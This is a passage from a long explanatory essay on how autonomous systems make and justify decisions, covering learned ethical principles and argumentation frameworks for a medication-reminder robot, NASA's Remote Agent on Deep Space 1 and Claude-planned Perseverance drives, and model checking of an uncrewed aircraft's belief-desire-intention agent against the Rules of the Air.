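In their first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist decides that the car should leave the driver in control. This option scores the same as taking over does for preventing a collision and staying in lane, but 2 points higher for respecting the driver's autonomy. GenEth stores these differences as (0, 0, 2) and stores the reverse, (0, 0, −2), as a comparison that the principle must reject. It starts with a clause that accepts both, then raises the clause's minimum differences until it rejects the reverse. The clause now accepts any action that is at most 1 point worse than the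 alternative on autonomy.

In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane on an empty road, and the ethicist wants the car to take over. The differences are (0, 2, −2). No single clause can fit both verdicts and exclude both reversals, so GenEth adds another. An action is now preferable if it is at most 1 point worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy, or if it is at least 1 point better on lane-keeping. The program continues this way until the principle matches every verdict. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth flags a contradiction, and the ethicist has to name a duty that the cases left out or use a wider range of scores.

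Anderson and Anderson tested the learned principles by asking five ethicists 28 questions from four domains, including medication reminders. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 percent. That figure makes the system look better than it should, because 60 percent of the questions were cases from the training set and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with every answer. The other four agreed 85 percent of the time. Still, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system on every question.

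Disagreement was greatest over whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment, a question uncomfortably close to the robot's problem with the medicine. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions that ethicists genuinely disagree about. They expect less disagreement about how machines should behave, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat one another.

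### When an argument is accepted

The principle ranks the actions but does not show how one consideration defeats another. For that, Liao and colleagues used a theory from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. An argumentation framework, as Dung defines it, is a set of arguments together with an attack relation, which lists which arguments attack which. Fox's argument triples record what each argument rests on, whereas Dung ignores the contents and looks only at the pattern of attacks. His definitions build on one another:

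- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another in it, or itself.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- The grounded extension is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

With finitely many arguments, a program can find the grounded extension by starting with an empty set, E₀, and repeating one step:

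Eₖ₊₁ = all the arguments that Eₖ defends

The first round collects the arguments that nothing attacks. Each later round adds any argument for which the arguments already collected defeat all of its attackers. The process stops when a round adds nothing.

Three of the robot's arguments illustrate the procedure. Its sensors report that the battery is low, that it is fully charged and that it is behaving abnormally.

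- A: The battery is low, because a sensor reports it.
- B: The battery is not low, because it is fully charged and, presumably, working normally.
- C: The battery is abnormal, because a sensor reports a fault.

B attacks A, and C attacks B by contradicting its presumption. Nothing attacks C, so it is accepted in the first round. C defeats B, A's only attacker, and so reinstates A, which is accepted in the second round. The third round changes nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C}.

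The accepted set also serves as an explanation, so nobody has to write a separate justification afterwards. A person who wants to know why the robot believes the battery is low can follow the attacks backwards. The only objection depended on the assumption that the battery was normal, and the fault report refutes that.

### Separate frameworks for beliefs and actions

Dung's theory does not specify where arguments come from. Assumption-based argumentation builds them from rules, facts and assumptions, and gives every assumption a contrary. An argument is a chain of rules leading from assumptions to a conclusion. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is the contrary of one of the other's assumptions. C attacks B because C concludes that the battery is abnormal, which is the contrary of B's assumption that the battery is not abnormal.

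Liao and colleagues use one such framework for beliefs and another for actions. The belief framework resolves conflicts between perceptions, as in the battery example. The action framework then takes the surviving perceptions as facts. It contains an argument for each action that satisfies at least one duty, and each argument assumes that the action's ethical consequences are acceptable. After the medicine is refused, these actions are charging, warning, notifying and seeking a task.

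The attacks come from the principle. Clause seven ranks warning above charging, so the framework contains an argument that the consequences of charging are not acceptable. Six such arguments attack charging, notifying or seeking a task. None attacks warning, so the framework accepts it. If someone asks why the robot did not charge its battery, the answer is that reducing harm to the patient outranks staying ready for work, even at some cost to her autonomy. Liao and colleagues prove that the accepted actions are always those the principle ranks first, so the explanation matches the robot's actual choice. They did not test whether patients or carers find such explanations useful.

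Correcting a false perception does not always change what the robot does. When the belief framework replaces "fully charged" with "low battery", charging's readiness score rises from 1 to 2, but warning still ranks above it under clause seven.

An error about the patient could matter more. If she took her pill while the robot was looking elsewhere and it recorded a refusal, it would threaten to report her for something she had not done. The belief framework in the example has rules only about the battery, so none of them could attack "refused medication", and the explanation for the warning would still look sound. A designer could add a rule that the pill dispenser's count overrides the robot's record, but would have to foresee the mistake first.

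### Recent systems

Writing rules and priorities by hand takes skill. rAIson, a platform from the start-up Argument Theory, lets experts create them by answering questions in ordinary language. Moraitis, Spanoudakis and Kakas (2026), in *RAISON*, illustrate the platform with a program that negotiates a salary. If an offer is close to the expected salary, the program has one argument for refusing and one for accepting. The first priority favours refusal. The second favours acceptance if planned raises would take the salary well above expectations within two years, and a third ranks the second above the first. An inference engine called Gorgias works out which option prevails and lists the arguments and priorities it used.

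The platform can handle several dozen options and several hundred rules. Moraitis and colleagues, who all work for the company, promise "absolute reliability" in the reasoning. At best this means Gorgias applies the rules correctly, so its decisions can still be bad if the rules or the facts are wrong. Moraitis and colleagues report no test of how often the decisions are good.

Other researchers have language models produce the arguments and a formal procedure judge them. In *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates plain English into candidate rules, and the user confirms each one before it takes effect. A conventional program alone decides which arguments are accepted, using the grounded extension.

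Medical guidelines are an obvious source of arguments. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) used a language model to extract arguments for and against each of nine treatments from the guidelines for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The model gave each argument a strength between 0 and 1 and recorded when it applies. For example, one objection applies only if the tumour involves a brain area with a critical function such as speech, or if the patient's score on a standard fitness scale is below 50.

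For a particular patient, the system drops the arguments that do not apply and combines the rest with a fixed formula. Arguments on the same side with strengths v₁, v₂ and so on have a joint strength of

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

If the treatment starts at strength b, and the joint strengths for and against it are s and a, its final strength is

b + (1 − b)(s − a) when s is larger, or b − b(a − s) when a is larger

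Suppose a treatment starts with a strength of 0.5 and has two arguments for it, of 0.8 and 0.5, and one against, of 0.6. The arguments for it combine to 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the argument against, so its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. These arguments determine the result, unlike a language model's written reasons, which may not be what produced its answer. But nobody can see why the model gave an argument 0.8 rather than 0.4. Dejl and colleagues found their system competitive with a reasoning model that chose treatments directly, while using a fraction of the computation.

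The evidence that formal argument improves accuracy is mixed. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) compared how well several methods predicted outcomes, such as which side won, in six sets of debates.

| Method | Accuracy on the debates (percent) |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, an earlier argumentation method | 65.7 at best |
| Language model answering directly | 74.4 |
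| Decision model that scores the possible answers | 77.0 |
| The new argumentation method | 78.4 |

ArgLLM did much worse than asking the language model directly, perhaps partly because it prompts for arguments for and against every claim, whether or not good ones exist. The new method draws its arguments from the positions of the people in the debate. It also starts from the decision model's score for the answer, and its accuracy falls when Han and colleagues replace that score with a neutral 0.5. Its advantage over the decision model alone is only 1.4 percentage points.

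A different method from the same paper did better at checking facts against retrieved documents. When two documents conflict, the more credible one attacks the other, and the method accepts the documents in the grounded extension. In all six comparisons, a language model that answered from only the accepted documents beat one given all the documents.

*ARGORA* (2026) describes a system that builds a graph of arguments from several language models acting as experts. The system can override the models' consensus when it conflicts with an outside judgement.

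### False premises, priorities and ties

All these procedures carry errors in their inputs through to their conclusions. If the robot's fault sensor is wrong and the battery is full, argument C is false, but no other argument attacks it. C therefore defeats B and reinstates A, and the robot wrongly concludes that the battery is low, even though its reasoning is valid.

Someone also has to decide which arguments attack each other and which attacks succeed. Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, consider a robot that can reach a pharmacy by three routes. The first crosses a neighbour's garden, the second crosses the road away from the crosswalk, and the third uses the crosswalk but goes through water that could damage the robot. Their designer ranks safety first, the robot's condition second and the neighbour's privacy third, so an argument based on safety defeats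 one based on the robot's condition, and the robot takes the third route. If the designer swapped the first two values, the objection to the water would defeat every argument for that route. The arguments for the other two routes would still fail, so the patient would get no medicine.

Priorities can also favour some people over others without anyone intending it. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes an assistive robot that uses argumentation to settle conflicts between its users' preferences. Its designers warn that a caregiver's arguments about health may be better grounded than those of the person receiving care. The robot could then systematically side with the caregiver, reducing the other person's autonomy.

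Sometimes the attacks between arguments don't determine which one to accept. The full version of Liao and colleagues' battery example contains a further argument, D, that the battery is not fully charged because it is low. B and D attack each other. The fault report resolves the conflict by defeating B, but without it the robot would have two equally defensible positions, one in which the battery is full and one in which it is low. Dung calls these positions preferred extensions, meaning admissible sets of arguments to which nothing more can be added. The grounded extension would contain neither view of the battery.

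The designers of CONSULT, a decision aid for people recovering from a stroke, chose the grounded extension because of that caution. Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues, in *Towards an Argumentation System for Supporting Patients in Self-Managing their Chronic Conditions*, give the example of a doctor who tells a patient that tests show he has had a mini-stroke. The patient replies that he did not feel one. The two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty and CONSULT cannot recommend anything until someone adds an argument for preferring the doctor's view. A doctor and patient can discuss the disagreement, but a robot alone with a patient needs a fallback action, because doing nothing may be the most dangerous option.

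Defenders of the approach reply that people can at least find these faults and dispute them. Ferretti, Tamargo and colleagues (2017), in *An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems*, describe reasons as "more open to discussion and criticism" than a formula for a utility function. A relative who thinks the robot gives too little weight to autonomy can point to clause seven, and the Andersons can trace that clause to the cases behind it.

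Newer systems let users act on such objections. In *ArgLLM-App* (2026), a user can change an argument's strength or add a counterargument, and the program revises its answer. Dejl and colleagues also make corrections apply to later patients. In the invented treatment example, a doctor who judges the objection decisive can raise its strength from 0.6 to 1. This lowers the treatment's strength from 0.65 to 0.45, and also lowers it for every future patient to whom the objection applies. In one of their case studies, a correction prompted by a single patient substantially improved the system's recommendations. But a mistaken correction is also more dangerous, because it would affect every later patient to whom it applies.

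The reply is strongest when a knowledgeable person can read the arguments before anyone acts on them, as a doctor choosing a cancer treatment can. A patient whom the robot wrongly accuses of refusing her pill may understand which premise is false. But unless the robot accepts her correction, or someone else is there to make it, the robot will notify the overseer if its warning is ignored.

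## Spacecraft that plan for themselves: Deep Space 1 and the Perseverance rover

The care robot can notify an overseer, who may reach the patient within minutes. A spacecraft can also call for help, but the answer takes longer to arrive. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), a release from JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover. A radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to cover that distance. In December 2025, when Perseverance made the two drives described in the release, Mars was much farther away and a signal took about 20 minutes.

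On the second drive, the rover covered 246 metres in two and a half hours, or about 1.6 metres a minute. If its camera had shown soft sand ahead, the picture would have taken 20 minutes to reach Earth, and an order to stop would have taken another 20 to get back. By then the rover would have driven about 66 metres farther, so a person watching the pictures could not have supervised the drive.

Space agencies traditionally deal with the delay by making decisions in advance. Engineers write a timed list of commands for the spacecraft to carry out. If something breaks, the spacecraft normally switches to a safe state and waits for instructions. This protects the hardware but halts the work, so it doesn't help when a task cannot wait. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, give the example of the Cassini probe's entry into orbit around Saturn, for which engineers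 designed responses to many faults beforehand. Doing the same for every phase of a mission would cost too much.

### The Remote Agent

Bernard and colleagues built the Remote Agent, a program that could make such decisions on board. In May 1999 it controlled NASA's Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched the previous October to test 12 new technologies, including an ion engine. The program received only two goals: to run the engine for at most 12 hours, and to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit. It had to find the commands itself, using a planner, an executive and a diagnosis engine called Livingstone.

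The planner works from a model of the spacecraft's possible activities and the constraints on them. For example, the model contains these constraints on running the ion engine:

- The engine must be in standby immediately before and after.
- The spacecraft must point in one direction throughout.
- The activity uses 2,416 watts.

Under another constraint, the spacecraft can't take pictures while the engine is running. The planner starts with an incomplete plan, which has only the goals and the spacecraft's present state, and adds whatever the constraints require. For example, the spacecraft has to photograph asteroids to work out its orbit, so the planner adds a turn if the camera isn't pointing at them. When two activities conflict, the planner goes back and tries a different choice. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to produce on Deep Space 1's 20-megahertz processor.

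That is far too slow for handling small problems as they arise, so the executive handles them. It breaks each activity into individual commands, sends them and checks that they worked. If an activity depends on a condition, such as the camera being on, the executive records the condition in a table and interrupts the activity if it stops holding. Plans also have some slack in their timing, so the executive can often fix a fault without abandoning the plan.

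Livingstone works out what state the hardware is in. Its model gives each component a short list of modes. A switch's modes include on, off, stuck on and stuck off. The model describes the behaviour expected in each mode in rough terms, such as "some current" or "no current", which engineers can write down long before they know the exact figures. Livingstone then searches for the most likely combination of modes that fits the commands sent and the sensor readings received.

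Every component that can fail also has an "unknown" mode, which is compatible with any behaviour, so Livingstone can infer that a part has failed in a way no engineer foresaw. The trigger that Fox and Krause proposed for medical decisions depended on knowing which observations are abnormal. Livingstone needs only a mismatch between its model's predictions and the sensor readings, although the model must predict correctly.

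### From a sensor reading to a new plan

The engineers could not rely on a fault occurring during the experiment, so they simulated four by feeding the Remote Agent false readings. In the first, the camera would not switch off.

The plan called for the camera to be turned off after it photographed the asteroids. Once the executive sends that command, Livingstone's model predicts that the switch sensor will read "off" and that no current will flow. In an illustration from Bernard and colleagues, the current sensor instead reads 0.3 amps. A fault in that sensor alone could explain the reading. If the switch sensor also reads "on", a single faulty sensor cannot explain both readings, and the most likely explanation is that the switch is still on.

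Livingstone then uses the same model to find the easiest way to reach the state the executive requested. It first suggests sending the command again. If repeated attempts fail, Livingstone diagnoses the switch as permanently stuck, and the executive has no recovery options left. It drops the plan, puts the spacecraft into standby and reports the camera's condition to the planner. The planner then makes a new plan for the same goals, in which the camera stays on and keeps using power.

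JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports that the Remote Agent completed this process successfully on 17 May. It dealt with the other three simulated faults four days later. It reset an electronics unit that had stopped responding, and it correctly attributed a false reading to the sensor instead of the device it was measuring. The last fault was a thruster valve stuck closed. The spacecraft's drift in orientation showed only that one of two valves had stuck, but the same change of control mode would compensate for either, so Livingstone did not need to find out which.

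An engineer can follow this chain from the prediction and the conflicting reading to the changed assumption in the new plan. But the engineers had chosen these faults and put them in the model beforehand. The tests showed that the parts worked together, but were much weaker evidence of how the system would handle problems they had not anticipated.

### A deadlock in flight

Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, report that the program took control at 11:04 on Monday morning, California time. At about seven the next morning, the engineers noticed the first problem: the program had not turned off the ion engine as planned. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, but the spacecraft did not appear to be in danger. The engineers collected what information they could and ended the test. By late afternoon they had found the cause, a timing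 error in the executive.

The executive runs several tasks at once, and a scheduler switches the processor between them. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how two of these tasks, here called A and B, could block each other:

1. A checks a counter, finds that no new signal has arrived, and decides to sleep until one does.
2. Before A falls asleep, the scheduler switches to B, which sends the signal. A has already checked the counter, so it does not notice.
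3. A falls asleep and waits for a signal that has already come.
4. B waits for a signal from A, which A will send only after it wakes.

Programmers call this a deadlock. They usually prevent it by putting the check and the decision to sleep in a "critical section", which the scheduler may not interrupt. The executive's programmers had left out this protection.

In its release, JPL praised the Remote Agent for providing the clues to its own fault. Bernard and colleagues say more modestly that the program's routine messages to Earth helped the engineers narrow down the cause. Livingstone could not have diagnosed the fault, because its model covered switches, valves and other hardware but not the executive's code.

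The team wrote a correction, but the mission's managers declined to send it. They thought it had not been tested enough and that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in the remaining six hours of tests. A review board had been similarly cautious in the months before the flight, when it rejected six of the last ten proposed changes because any change might introduce a new error and there was little time to retest the whole system.

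During the final test on Friday, a message about the ion engine's state never reached the Remote Agent. The program's record of that state was then wrong, though its general model of how engines work was unaffected. By luck, the error did no harm. The designers had known that a lost message could cause this, but they considered repeating messages periodically beyond the scope of an experiment.

NASA announced that the Remote Agent experiment had met 100 percent of its objectives. The objectives were to demonstrate capabilities, such as making a plan on board and recovering from a simulated fault, and included no target for reliability. The program could therefore meet them all despite two unplanned failures in 35 hours of control. Throughout the experiment, the spacecraft's ordinary software could shut the Remote Agent down, and controllers on Earth could do so with a single command.

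### Model checking, and why the error survived

Two years before the flight, Havelund's group at NASA's Ames Research Center had found the same kind of error elsewhere in the executive. They used model checking, which automatically searches every reachable state of a model of a program for one that breaks a stated property.

Even two small tasks of ten steps each show the advantage of model checking over testing. The scheduler can interleave their steps in 184,756 orders. A test run tries only one, and the tester usually can't choose which. But each task can be at only 11 points, counting the start and the end, so there are at most 121 combinations of positions, and a model checker can visit them all. A real program also has variables, which multiply the number of states, so engineers have to simplify the program before checking it. When the checker finds a forbidden state, it prints the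 steps that lead there.

In 1997 the group studied the part of the executive that keeps track of the conditions each task depends on. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model for the SPIN model checker. They then stated two properties, that a task must release its claims on all these conditions before it ends, and that if a condition fails, every task relying on it must eventually stop.

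The search took between half a second and 20 seconds for each version of the model, but building the model had taken about 12 person-weeks. The search revealed five errors, four of which broke one of the two properties. In one of these, a monitoring task could check for changes, find none and suspend itself just after a change had occurred. The Remote Agent's programmers said that testing would probably not have found these errors. But the group had made its simplifications informally, so finding no errors in the model would not have proved that the original code had none.

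Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the same kind of error still reached space. In 1997 they set out to evaluate the method, and they had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole executive. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after that study had ended, repeating a mistake they had already corrected in another part of the program.

Ordinary testing also missed the error. JPL reports that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without a deadlock. If those runs had been a fair sample of flight conditions, they would have given 95 percent confidence that the error occurred in fewer than one run in a thousand. But the order in which tasks run depends on details such as the operating system and the computer's other tasks, which were different on the spacecraft. The team had also focused its formal tests on the models of the spacecraft and tested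 the programs that used them mainly as a side effect.

After the flight, Havelund's group tested whether model checking could have caught the deadlock. They obtained the code on a Friday, without being told where the error was, and gave themselves until Monday. One team read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second team built a small model of the suspect part, and by Sunday a model checker had found the deadlock that had stopped the executive in flight.

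This is good evidence that the method can confirm a suspicion quickly, but weaker evidence that it would have found the error before launch, because both teams knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and their members recognised the pattern from 1997. Later researchers also applied model checking to an agent's choices, as in the case of the uncrewed aircraft discussed later.

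### Perseverance's drives in December 2025

Perseverance landed on Mars in February 2021. Its human drivers normally study the terrain and mark out a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts following new instructions. For the drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL's engineers gave this job to Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, which can also interpret images.

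According to JPL, Claude received high-resolution orbital photographs and data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that the engineers also supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in a specialised language for Mars rovers.

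The engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. The simulation showed whether the commands would work with the rover's software, where the rover would go and what hazards it might meet. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

JPL says in its release that the route was planned without input from human route planners, and it mentions no corrections. Anthropic reports that the engineers made minor ones. Where the route went through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, photographs taken from the ground showed the ripples more clearly than those from orbit, so the drivers divided that stretch more finely. Claude had not seen the ground photographs, although JPL says the model used the same imagery and data as human planners.

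The correction may have been small, but sand is a serious danger to a rover. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out. The correction also suggests a limit to simulation, since a virtual rover can only encounter hazards that are in the terrain data. Here people caught the problem by comparing the route with a second source of information.

Perseverance still made some decisions itself. Its AutoNav system steers around obstacles between waypoints, using what the rover can see from its position. An animation from the second drive shows AutoNav calculating several possible paths as the rover moves. AutoNav cannot see far enough to plan a whole route, so Claude and the engineers chose the general course and left the exact path to the rover.

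Two successful drives are too few to estimate how often such a route would be dangerous. Neither account compares Claude's routes with ones that human drivers planned for the same ground. The engineers' estimate that using Claude would halve route-planning time is a forecast, and it comes from the company that sells the model.

In 2026 most of the reported progress came from the rover's onboard software. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported in August that AutoNav handled nearly all of the driving, while NASA was still testing AI for preparing routes. By October, Perseverance had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world, mostly steering itself (Farkas, 2026, *NASA's Perseverance Just Broke The Off-World Driving Record, While Mostly Steering Itself*).

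Perseverance also plans on board, as the Remote Agent did. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes a program called On Board Planner, which since October 2023 has adjusted the rover's schedule to current conditions and to how long activities actually take. Before then, people on Earth set the time for each activity, and the rover often sat idle when it finished one early. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10 percent.

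### Checking the planner or checking the plan

The Remote Agent carried out new plans without human approval, so the engineers had to gain confidence in the planner beforehand. With Claude, people reviewed the plans and tested them in a simulator before sending them to Mars, so the engineers could use a planner whose workings they did not understand.

An explicit model made the first approach possible. A spacecraft engineer could read the rule about photographs and engine thrust and correct it if it was wrong, whereas Claude's learned weights contained no such readable rule.

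However, the engineers could not predict everything the planner would do by reading the Remote Agent's model. Bernard and colleagues found that different parts of the model sometimes rested on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down. The engineers had also tested the planner with turns of up to 20 minutes, although some real turns took more than an hour. In some situations the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan in the time available.

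The engineers could not test every case, because a fault might force the planner to start again at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day experiment. Instead, they used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests around them. The tests revealed two more errors, and the team calculated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5 percent of possible starting times. A learned planner has no such list of rules that engineers could use to work out where the difficult cases are.

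Even so, the planner worried its engineers in flight. While making its first plan, it searched differently from the way they had seen on the ground, and they did not know why. The spacecraft had a different file of asteroids to photograph, which was harmless, but the engineers could trace this only after the planner had acted on it.

Checking each plan avoids having to predict everything a planner might do, and checking a route is often easier than finding one. But checking only protects against errors that the check can detect, and it takes up time that the planner was supposed to save. It suits Perseverance because a parked rover can usually wait for its next route, whereas a spacecraft responding to a fault during a critical manoeuvre cannot wait for a review on Earth.

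Matt Wallace, who manages JPL's Exploration Systems Office, would like to put intelligent systems on board rovers, helicopters and drones. If such a system planned and followed its own routes during a drive, any checks would also have to run on board. Explicit constraints like the Remote Agent's could handle part of this checking, since missions already checked commands against written flight rules before the Remote Agent used those rules to generate plans. The rover would have the ground-level photographs that Claude lacked, but another program would have to detect, as the drivers did, sand ripples that called for a more careful route.

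## An uncrewed aircraft run by beliefs, goals and plans

On Deep Space 1, model checking exposed errors in how a program carried out its plans. A group at the University of Liverpool later used the method to check the decisions of their own program, which takes the pilot's place in a simulated uncrewed aircraft.

A company seeking approval for a crewed aircraft must show that the aircraft and its systems are safe, but it doesn't have to certify the pilot, because regulators assume a qualified crew. Once software replaces the pilot, the company must also justify the software's decisions. Webster, Fisher and colleagues responded to this regulatory gap in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), where they proposed checking such software against the Rules of the Air, the British regulations that pilots follow. They regarded compliance as evidence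 for certification but didn't consider it sufficient.

### The belief-desire-intention cycle

The program has a belief-desire-intention architecture, which computer scientists developed in the 1990s from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, define desires as the agent's long-term goals and intentions as the goals it is actively pursuing. The agent is the part of the software that makes high-level decisions.

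The group wrote its agent in Gwendolen, a programming language for such systems. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. The 2011 version had 44 plans, and two of them, in plain notation, deal with an object straight ahead:

```
WHEN  new goal: decide what to do (object ahead, course change due)
IF    belief: normal flight
THEN  add goal: handle the object

WHEN  new goal: handle the object
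IF    beliefs: normal flight, direction D
THEN  delete belief: normal flight
      replace belief: direction D, with: direction right
      add beliefs: emergency avoidance, object approaching
      add goal: ask the other systems for news
```

The cycle begins when the agent requests updates from its sensor and navigation systems and stores them as beliefs. If the sensor detects an object ahead while the navigation system indicates a change of course, the agent adopts the goal of deciding between them. This goal triggers the first plan, whose condition holds because the aircraft is in normal flight. The plan's only step adds a second goal, which triggers the second plan. The agent sets the direction to "right", and conventional flight control software calculates how to move the control surfaces. The agent then requests updates again.

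The agent swaps the two directions inside a lock, so no other task can interrupt the swap. The deadlock on Deep Space 1 occurred because the code lacked this kind of protection.

Programmers write all these plans in advance. The Remote Agent's planner could put together a sequence of activities that nobody had written down, but this agent only selects from its library. This makes its behaviour easier to check, but it has no way to respond when no plan fits.

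### Turning a rule into a logical property

Under the Rules of the Air, two aircraft approaching head-on and in danger of collision must each turn right. Webster and colleagues expressed this as

□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

The box means "at every moment from now on", B means "the agent believes" and the arrow means "implies". Whenever the agent believes that an object is approaching head-on, it must also believe that its direction is to the right.

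The formula leaves out part of the rule. The regulation also covers aircraft that are only approximately head-on, and it applies only when there is a danger of collision, so the sensor has to check both conditions before it sends a message. The formula represents the turn only as a belief about direction, and the flight control software must carry it out.

The group chose two other rules for the first study. Aircraft near an aerodrome must turn left unless told otherwise, which can conflict with the first rule, and aircraft need permission to taxi. The full regulations run to about 15,000 words, and many are too vague to translate easily. Some depend on what another pilot intends or what is likely to happen.

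The group checked the program with Agent Java PathFinder, an extension of a model checker from NASA's Ames Research Center. The tool runs the agent program itself, so nobody has to write a separate model that might differ from the code. Havelund's group at Ames had spent 12 person-weeks writing a simplified model of part of the Remote Agent.

The checker needs incoming messages, which a simulated environment supplies by choosing at random whether, for example, the sensor reports an object. The checker explores every possible outcome of each choice. Ten rounds of three yes-or-no messages can produce more than a billion sequences, but many lead to the same state.

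Dennis, Fisher and colleagues point out in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) that this method needs no detailed model of the outside world. It covers any information the agent might receive, including combinations that could never occur in a real flight.

### The errors that the checker found

The 2011 program satisfied all three properties. Webster and colleagues then deliberately introduced an error, so that avoiding an object no longer took priority over ordinary navigation. Near an aerodrome, the faulty program began a right turn to avoid the object but then turned left to follow the aircraft's course, and the checker detected the error.

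They also added an exception to the rule. If the approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would take both aircraft the same way, so the new version of the agent turns left. This version no longer satisfied the original property, so the group replaced it with separate properties for an aircraft that intends to turn right, one that intends to turn left and one whose intention is unknown. All three held. A good pilot would make the same exception, but people had to make that judgment, because the checker can show that a program matches a property but not that the property is right.

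*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air, and most of the others from expert interviews about "airmanship", the good practice expected of a competent pilot. For example, the agent must know its fuel level before it starts to taxi and find a new route if airspace closes ahead.

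Most of the properties held at first, but some failed. One of these required the agent to eventually delete every belief about its fuel level, so that an old figure could not remain beside a new one. The check failed after 28 states, in 5 minutes 41 seconds. The checker's record showed the aircraft parked at Sumburgh airport in Shetland at the end of its mission, with the agent still believing it had 200 litres of fuel. The agent received a fuel report at three points in the flight but deleted the belief at only two of them.

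With two fuel levels in memory, the agent might have approved a route for which it had too little fuel. Flight simulation had missed the error because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel. The group added a deletion step to one plan and ran the check again. This time the check passed, covering 365 states in just under two hours.

That is about 20 seconds per state, so a program with 10,000 states would take more than two days to check at the same rate. In the first study, checking a simpler version of the agent written for SPIN, the checker that Havelund's group had used, took only milliseconds per rule. But SPIN had no built-in way to represent beliefs or goals, which made more advanced behaviour hard to program. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) compares the aircraft study to checking that a human pilot obeys the rules, but warns that the number of states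 can grow until no checker can search them all.

Most of the properties also leave out time and distance. In the 2014 version, an agent that believes there is an intruder must "eventually" switch to emergency avoidance. An agent that waited a minute would satisfy this property, even though the aircraft might have collided by then. Webster and colleagues suggest that other model checkers could check deadlines.

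They considered distance for one rule, which forbids flying within 500 feet of people, vehicles or structures, and they applied it to other aircraft too. They added positions, speeds and headings to the simulated surroundings and checked a single head-on encounter at sensor ranges from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in one-metre steps. The rule held at every range. At the longest range, the aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the checker's model but 820 feet apart in a detailed flight simulator.

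The model had let the aircraft change heading instantly. Adding a realistic rate of turn reduced the separation it calculated to 929 feet, and the rule still held. The remaining error of 109 feet was harmless here because the margin was large. With a true separation of 450 feet, an error of that size would have hidden a violation.

More physical detail can also make a check less thorough. If the simulated traffic never approaches head-on, the checker never reaches the plans for that situation. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

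### Ranked principles for emergencies

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) extends Gwendolen to handle situations where no plan applies or a plan the agent tried has failed. The agent then requests new options from a separate planner. The planner labels each option with the ethical principles it might violate. Each principle has a numerical rank, which is higher for more serious violations.

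The agent chooses the option whose worst violation has the lowest rank. If two options tie, it chooses the one with fewer violations at that rank. If they are still tied, it compares violations at the next rank down.

In one emergency, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner returns three options:

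| Option | Principles at risk, with their ranks | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), airport equipment (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | Crewed aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left. If it had simply counted the principles at risk, it would have gone straight on towards the crewed aircraft.

Under this method, no number of minor violations can outweigh a more serious one, so designers don't have to decide how many runway lights are worth one injury. But the method ignores probability, so the agent treats a remote chance of hitting the worker the same as a near certainty. An expected utility calculation would distinguish between the two.

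The ranks also have to be right. The program listing in the 2013 paper gives these four in reverse order, presumably by mistake. An agent that applied the stated rule to the ranks as listed would continue towards the crewed aircraft, and a proof that it had chosen the most ethical option would still succeed.

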